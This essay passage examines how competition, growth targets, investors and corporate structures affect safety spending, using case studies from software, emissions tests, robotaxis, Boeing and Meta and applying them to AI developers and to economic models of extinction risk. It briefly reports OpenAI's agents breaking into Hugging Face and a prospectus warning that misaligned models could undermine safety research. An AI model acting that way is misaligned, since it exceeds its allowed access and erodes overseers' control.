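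Tsoy limits the results to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The cost formula relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows. Researchers can measure this decline for frequent mistakes, but not for a disaster that has never happened. The mathematics also requires accident costs to be small compared with an agency's margin on each sale. A catastrophe would violate that condition, and most of its victims would be neither the agency nor its customers. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, which removes the safety-performance tradeoff that the race models depend on.

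### Software patches

Software security nearly meets the conditions for competition to make products safer. A security flaw exposes the software's own users to attack, and users can see how long a vendor takes to release a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. The same flaw often affects several vendors' products at once, so users can compare the vendors' responses.

In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), Arora, Forman and colleagues used flaws shared by several vendors to estimate how competition affects patching. They found that vendors released patches 52 days sooner on average because users penalize a vendor that is slower than its direct rivals. Separately, patches arrived about 24 days sooner because one vendor's patch can reveal a shared flaw to attackers, so every other affected vendor has to hurry, even if it sells a completely different kind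 of product. Higher sales were also associated with faster patching, by about 2.5 days for every 10% increase.

The journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), compares flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and again finds both effects. But it measures how quickly vendors patch products already on sale. A vendor could rush its software out and still patch it quickly, so the result doesn't show that competition makes vendors more careful before release.

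Evidence from web browsers points the other way. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, starts with a model in which browsers are free and compete for users through security. With *n* evenly matched browsers, each chooses the security level

*s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ)*

where *B* is the share of users who will never switch, *a* is the revenue from each user and *φ* is the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing, because its users have no alternative. Two competitors invest the most. With three, each invests about 6% less than with two, and with four about 13% less. If half of all users are loyal, every firm's level falls by 29%.

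The fraction *(n − 1)/n²* also appears in Polborn's 2025 model of dangerous technologies, where each added rival beyond the second weakens a player's incentive to be reckless. In Jo's model, firms win by being secure, so each added rival instead weakens the incentive to be careful.

Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but the effect was weaker when one vendor was dominant. More dominant vendors also patched more slowly. A later version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018.

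Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 and counted the vendors affected by each flaw, including vendors in other markets. Jo instead measured how concentrated the browser market was. Because Jo studied only this one market, which had just a few large vendors, other changes in it could explain part of the result. Neither set of findings favours a monopoly, but Jo's gives a reason to doubt that a fifth or sixth competitor adds much.

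### Emissions tests

Competition has a different effect when customers want a less strict product. New York State requires emissions tests for cars but leaves the testing to private facilities, mostly repair shops. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not part of the transaction. The state fixes the price of a test, so facilities cannot compete by charging less.

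*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, so the facility could lose profitable repair work. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the year and area. About 93% of cars passed anyway, so each additional competitor led to a pass for roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

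Better repairs could also raise pass rates, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which set again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. This is good evidence that competition encouraged cheating, and that allowing one fewer unset indicator largely removed the effect.

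Another check, on 442 facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, gave a less clear result. These facilities had no customers to lose, so if competition alone explained the main result, the number of nearby facilities should not have affected their pass rates. Instead, their pass rates fell as the number rose. This rules out the idea that pass rates are higher at every kind of facility in crowded areas, but it suggests that crowded and isolated areas differ in ways the adjustments did not account for.

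New facilities reacted most strongly to competition. Each competitor raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established facilities. New facilities had few loyal customers and could not attract more with a low introductory price. State audits did not stop the practice, although New York carried out nearly 7,000 in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Competition does not always lead to misconduct, even when misconduct is profitable. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. That response is probably weak when a mechanic passes a polluting car in an emissions test, because the mechanic can't see anyone being harmed.

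Some customers of AI developers also want less strict safeguards. Anthropic's promise of fewer interventions on medical and biological questions appeals to people whose legitimate work is interrupted by the safeguards. A more accurate filter is better for everyone, but a customer with a harmless request benefits just as much from a filter that catches less, and has little reason to find out which kind they have.

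### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies have a commercial reason to be careful because passengers fear crashes, but the victims in the two accidents that most damaged the industry were pedestrians.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as one contributing factor. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. Decisions like these can save a firm money or make its tests run more smoothly at the expense of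 safety, but a careless firm could have made them even without competitors.

Uber's test car was carrying no paying customers who could have switched to a competitor. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco when one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023. A car with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car stopped after striking her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident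 was probably not the only reason.

Waymo expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009 and did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. By the spring of 2025, Uber and Cruise had both given up developing their own robotaxis, while Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. It has since opened in more.

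Waymo did not lose the market by being cautious, although a simple race model would predict that it would. But Waymo also had a parent company, Alphabet, that could pay for years of development with little revenue, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from the effect of money. Regulators also provided much of the pressure for safety that, in the market argument, comes from customers. They could see a crash on a public street, knew whose car was involved and had the power to take it off the road. A developer whose AI model helps someone commit a crime may face no such pressure, because the harm can be much harder to trace to the model.

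### Anthropic's "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company aims to show that a developer can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top", but warns that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom.

The argument is strongest for the kind of harm in Tsoy's model. A bank that uses an AI model suffers when the model invents facts or leaks customers' data. The bank can test for some of these faults, and some developers prevent them better than others. Those developers can win the bank's business, which gives their rivals a reason to catch up.

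Catastrophic risks meet the conditions much less well. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. The bank also cannot tell from ordinary use how likely such misuse is. It might still prefer a cautious developer because of its values or public image, but these are weaker motives than avoiding its own losses.

Rivals can also copy a safety practice because employees, journalists or governments expect them to, and some evidence suggests this has happened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. This sequence is consistent with a race to the top, but it does not prove that Anthropic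 caused the change. The evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting these policies in the month Anthropic adopted one, and governments were asking for them by the time of the Seoul summit.

Access for outside evaluators is a more recent case. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check whether the company kept its safety commitments. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies let the evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which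 gave the company its own reasons to invite scrutiny, so this may not be a pure case of imitation either.

These evaluators could make the race to the top work better, since buyers and governments would learn about safety practices they can't see from outside. They also cost a developer little compared with holding back a model. A rival can copy the practice without falling behind, so we can't infer from OpenAI's adoption of something similar whether it would match a sacrifice that lost it customers. Copying also removes the advantage that rewarded the first firm. When all three of Tsoy's travel agencies had made the same improvement, each was poorer than before, so firms have reason to match only the improvements that buyers or regulators will notice.

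Anthropic's strategy also requires it to stay near the front of the AI race, because rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is losing. But adding a strong competitor can make the race closer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful company that catches up with a reckless leader pushes that leader to take more risks, provided each knows the other's capability. Anthropic's presence improves safety overall only if the benefit of the practices it spreads outweighs the harm from this pressure, and nobody has measured either effect.

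Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example for the industry. In the essay, he asks governments to require other frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. He also treats limits on the pace of AI progress as requiring agreement among developers, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.

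## How do growth targets and investors affect safety spending?

Growth pressure often starts with a company's share price, which depends on the profits investors expect in later years. Once the company has signed contracts and hired staff based on those expectations, delaying a product becomes expensive.

### From a growth rate to a release date

A textbook formula shows how much a company's value can depend on expected growth. Suppose a company will pay its owners *D* next year, the payments will grow at a rate *g* every year after that, and investors want an annual return of *r*. The company is then worth

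*V = D/(r − g)*

If *D* is $1 billion and *r* is 10%, a company growing at 5% a year is worth $20 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth $16.7 billion, or 17% less. A company growing at 8% is worth $50 billion, and the same one-point cut reduces its value by a third. The formula does not work for a company growing as fast as an AI developer, because no company can grow faster than *r* forever. But the value of such a company is also sensitive to lower forecasts because, like that of the company growing at 8%, it lies mostly in profits the company has yet to earn.

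The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share.

A growing company also has to order equipment before the revenue to pay for it arrives. Suppose a company plans for revenue of $100 million next month, owes $95 million in fixed payments, and can't grow further until it launches a new product. If its plan assumes growth of 3% a year, launching a month late leaves it about $0.25 million short of the plan, and it can still make its payments. With planned growth of 10% a month, the same delay leaves it about $9 million short and unable to cover them.

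Paying employees in shares also puts this pressure on staff who might argue for a delay. An engineer with $1 million in shares loses $170,000 if the company's value falls by 17%. Shares can also encourage caution, since a disaster would wipe out their value, but only if staff think a disaster before they can sell is likely enough to matter.

Investors see a company's revenue every quarter, but they can hardly see the risk of a rare accident fall from 2% to 1%. This makes it hard for them to pay more for a safer company, although in principle they should, because they lose from disasters too. Managers who need to please investors therefore have reason to keep to the release date and cut work that earns nothing soon, such as long-term safety research.

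### Injuries and earnings targets

Caskey and Ozel tested this idea by matching government records of serious injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies. They looked for companies that had just met or barely beaten analysts' forecasts, because many of these had probably strained to do so, while companies that beat the forecasts easily had no need to.

About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that narrowly met their targets, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. Injuries were more common where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. Lower safety spending and faster work may therefore both have contributed. The link between narrowly meeting targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation,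 and among companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

The link between injuries and meeting targets was weaker where managers had more to lose from an injury, which makes it more likely that pressure to meet targets caused some of the injuries. But the link may also have another cause, because nobody assigned the targets at random. A company that just meets its forecast may also have had an unusually busy quarter, and busy workplaces have more accidents whatever investors expect.

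Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar pattern in aviation. In a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, reported by BYU News, an airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% that its financial performance was above or below its target. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their targets, not those far below them, which suggests that low profits alone don't explain the risk.

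Attention from investors can go along with better safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that managers discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts take part. Analysts may act as outside monitors, though a company about to narrowly miss their forecasts may still be tempted to cut safety spending.

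### Companies short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used government surveys of individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to test whether companies with less money have more injuries. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, compared with the average. Injuries did not predict debt in the same way, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

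For stronger evidence, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 reduced cash flow at other companies, and swings in oil prices changed it at a third group. In each case, they compared changes in injuries at affected workplaces with changes at similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash flow, especially at companies that already had a lot of debt. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%.

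Of the three main studies, this one has the best causal evidence, because one hidden difference between companies is unlikely to explain the results of three unrelated events. But it is not a randomized experiment, and it does not examine investors who demand growth from a company with plenty of cash.

Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs when a company breaks a condition of its loan, which lets them demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that this pressure made ordinary employees less safe.

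In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied accidents, which can harm customers as well as staff, at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, predicted 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it was not just due to some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

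The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, perhaps because inspectors watched them more closely or because they could borrow more easily in bad years. Accidents are so rare that the estimates for each size of airline are imprecise. Frontier developers resemble the largest airlines in their access to money, but they have not had decades of supervision by inspectors with comparable powers.

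### Boeing's 737 MAX

Pressure from Airbus helped produce one of the worst safety failures in modern aviation, even though Boeing had plenty of money. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul jet that used much less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because this would be faster and cheaper.

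The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

After an investigation, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that financial pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The manual for pilots did not mention the system. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work on the government's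 behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing could have afforded a second sensor and proper training, since it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Omitting them did not serve shareholders in the end. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the sensor and training would have cost.

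In the Boeing case, pressure from Airbus can't be separated from pressure from investors, because Boeing needed the same sales to compete with Airbus and to satisfy investors. Aircraft design also mattered. Airbus faced an equally strong competitor, but the A320 stands higher off the ground and had room for larger engines without a comparable change in handling, so Airbus had to give up less safety to bring its new version out quickly.

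### Meta's research on young users

Meta's revenue depended on how much people used its products. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave reporters and Congress internal research about Instagram. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for 11 of 12 problems in the research, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both figures come from users' own impressions, so neither shows what Instagram caused.

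According to a complaint by Massachusetts, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked Mark Zuckerberg in August 2021 to invest more in users' well-being. Clegg repeated the request in November, and a finance executive answered that staffing was too constrained. Meta made a profit of $39 billion that year. This account relies on internal messages selected by a prosecutor, and Meta disputes the picture they give, but they describe Meta choosing other priorities when it could afford more safety staff.

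Juries have since ruled against Meta in two cases. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

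The New Mexico penalty equals less than four days of Meta's 2021 profit, although thousands of other claims were pending when the jury set it. Neither jury had to decide whether pressure to grow explained Meta's conduct. The cases may discourage companies from studying harm, because plaintiffs relied heavily on Meta's own research, and a company that does no such research has fewer damaging documents to hand over.

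### How strong is the pressure on AI developers?

Anthropic's finances illustrate how expected growth makes delays costly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes figures that the company added to its prospectus on November 2. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The increase from the second quarter was 47%, or nearly 14% a month. If growth at that rate depended on a new model, delaying its release by a month would leave revenue about 12% below plan.

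Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Such commitments resemble debt, which was associated with more injuries in Cohn and Wardlaw's data. The comparison is rough, since the payments extend over about two decades and Anthropic might be able to resell capacity it does not need.

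Investors expected rapid growth even before the company went public. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of providing the service. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year from its third-quarter rate to reach that range. The company's market value later rose far above $965 billion.

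Anthropic was not short of money. Its operating loss of $567 million was about 3% of revenue, and the two main causes were $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Renting at short notice costs much more than using capacity under long contracts. That Anthropic paid the higher price suggests it thought making customers or researchers wait would be expensive.

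OpenAI appears to have depended more on outside money than Anthropic has. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. The two companies may calculate these figures differently, so the figures are a poor guide to which company is better run. But a company losing that much has to keep persuading investors that its growth will continue.

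In its prospectus, Anthropic presents greater reliance on AI to do its research as both a danger to its safety work and a condition of staying competitive. According to Nolan, the company warns in the risk section that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Yet as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves AI.

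In November Anthropic added to its risk section that it "may imminently" reach its safety framework's threshold for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. Lawyers draft risk sections partly to prevent later lawsuits, so a warning there does not show how likely the company thinks a problem is. This warning is more informative than most because it describes something Anthropic expected to happen soon.

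### Should AI developers sell shares to the public?

The argument about going public began in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Fortune (2026) took the filing as a sign that Anthropic intended to go public before OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's offering.

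AI stocks fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the market's reaction gives developers a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely think they should. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that developers must keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years.

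SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a high valuation for Anthropic would indicate that investors prefer safety to speed. The valuation was high, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). However, investors had questioned its price during a sharp fall in AI stocks, and KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reported that no other technology offerings remained on the fall calendar.

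Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each in its IPO. They opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This rise does not show that investors were paying for safety, because revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, which would attract buyers to a careless company too. A useful test would compare the share price before and after Anthropic gave up significant revenue for safety, at a time with little other news.

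Anthropic's stock market listing creates some of the conditions that Caskey and Ozel studied. Analysts now set targets for the company, and it will report results every quarter. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150 on the first day of trading, and that employees could sell 10% of their shares that day. Their remaining shares tie their wealth to a price they can now check every day.

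Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak later found that workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, perhaps because leaving the stock market relieved short-term pressure. This supports the critics, but private equity firms also change a company's managers and methods, which could explain the fall. And a private AI developer already has investors who expect fast growth, so being private may not relieve the pressure.

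Public companies must also disclose more. Anthropic's prospectus gave details of its finances and of how close it was to a threshold in its safety framework, and buyers of its shares can sue if the company misleads them about something important. This helps investors monitor the company, although they have less reason to examine risks to other people.

The best argument for listing on a stock exchange is that it raises money that can pay for safety. A company with large reserves can hold back a model and still pay its suppliers, and it can pay for tests that a poorer rival would skip. Cohn and Wardlaw's results support this, as does the example of Waymo, whose parent company funded years of slow development. But Boeing and Meta could have paid for more safety and did not. New money improves safety most when a company was unable to pay for it before, and investors usually provide money to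 finance growth. The record sum that Anthropic raised is less than a tenth of its purchase commitments.

### Public-benefit companies, trusts and foundations

AI developers have tried to protect safety decisions by limiting what investors can demand. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against other interests, including the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives directors a legal defence if shareholders complain that caution cost them money.

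Public benefit corporation status only weakly obliges directors to be cautious. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects, but only shareholders can sue over a failure to do so. In a listed company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom an AI system might harm cannot sue on this ground. Courts will also normally accept any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, as long as a reasonable person could have made it.

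Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger protection. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a separate share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board for delaying a model, but they can sell their shares and lower the value of everyone else's.

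Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold shares, so many of the people who could overrule it would lose money from a delay. Mowshowitz also describes the Trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. The appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, which Anthropic announced in 2026, fits that description.

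OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later limited how much its investors could earn. In October 2025 it removed those limits and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters.

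That commitment is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, but the foundation is less independent of the business than Anthropic's trustees are. The foundation held shares in the company worth about $130 billion at the time of the change, so it gains when the company grows. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

Under OpenAI's earlier structure, a nonprofit board had full legal control of the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Employees had been expecting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, though many may simply have trusted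 him more than the board. The episode shows that legal control gives a board little power if the staff can take their work to another company. The board had not presented the dismissal as a decision about a dangerous product, so the episode is not evidence that investors overrode a safety measure.

More recent decisions are better evidence that AI developers will sometimes accept a commercial cost, though they don't show that these structures are the reason. When Altman postponed OpenAI's offering, the company gave up an early chance to raise money but also avoided selling shares in the market that fell sharply in November. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, the government responded by ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company warned investors that the dispute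 might drive away other customers.

Anthropic's founders were running the company when it refused, so their convictions could explain the decision even if the Trust had no influence on it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take control only after enough founders have left.

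## How much risk is faster economic growth worth?

Directors who may legally put safety ahead of profit still have to decide how much growth to give up for it. Economists have studied this choice for society as a whole, often by asking what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth. Their answers range from about 1% to more than 90%, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

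### The case for speed

In 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five. Fewer than one in 25 do today, largely because richer societies could develop and pay for medicine, clean water and better food. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and that American living standards are about 50 times those of the poorest countries. An economy doubles in 35 years if it grows at 2% a year, and in about seven if it grows at 10%. If AI raised growth that much, many people who would otherwise spend their whole lives in poverty could escape it.

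Delay therefore harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. If treatments developed with AI could prevent just 1% of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can tell which of today's patients a treatment that doesn't exist yet would have saved.

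Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), compares building it to a risky operation for a heart patient who will die of the disease without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe.

But extinction would kill so many people that even a small chance of it matters. With about 8.3 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide from all causes in 16 months.

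### Jones's AI dilemma

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, compares the two sides with a simple model. While society runs an advanced AI, consumption per person grows by *g* a year, but each year there is a chance *δ* that the AI kills everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ × v(c) ≤ g*

Here *c* is consumption per person and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

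Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%. In the first year, the expected loss of life is worth 6% of a year's consumption and growth adds 10%, so society should go ahead. But as people grow richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them, so the value of life rises. When *v* reaches 10, society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with *γ*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before.

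With a *γ* of 1, *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much as at the start. By then society has accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With a *γ* of 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. With a *γ* of 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%. Jones invented the 1% figure for illustration, and the results are very sensitive to it. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is 10%, so society should never start for any of these values of *γ*.

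In Jones's other model, society takes a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite, and it may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in each case.

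| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***γ* = 1.01** | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| ***γ* = 2** | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| ***γ* = 3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little to welfare when *γ* is 2. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, no amount of consumption can lift welfare above 7. Risking death for infinite consumption is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually provide half of the gain from 6 to 7, which reduces the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

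This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because they add years rather than improve each one. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, so a doubled lifespan is worth only about a third more than a normal one. That would justify a risk of about 25% even if nobody became richer.

Most economists use values of *γ* above 1, and Jones finds the implications of lower values unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. The limits for *γ* of 2 or 3 are therefore more believable, but they still assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. If extinction is worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower. The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer.

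### AI's effect on growth so far

Growth of 10% a year is far above anything AI has produced yet. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect was small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the rise in share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6%.

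These figures measure the effects of spending on AI and of the wealth investors expect from it. The gains in Jones's model come instead from using AI to produce more. Furman, who led President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI has had little effect on productivity across the economy, and they think the recent improvement in American productivity probably began for other reasons.

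According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?") (Feng, 2026), Furman predicted in July that annual productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

One extra percentage point of growth would justify much less risk than 10 would. In Jones's simpler model, with *v* at 6, the highest acceptable risk is 1.7% a year if AI adds 10 points of growth and 0.17% if it adds one. But AI that adds only one point may also be less dangerous. Jones notes that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten humanity, so it would be a mistake to weigh one point of growth against the risk from AI that could add 10.

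The productivity figures also come from a time when most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They are good evidence that AI has not yet caused explosive growth, but weak evidence about what would happen if it automated scientific research.

### How much should society spend on safety?

Society can also pay to reduce the risk, not just accept or refuse it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

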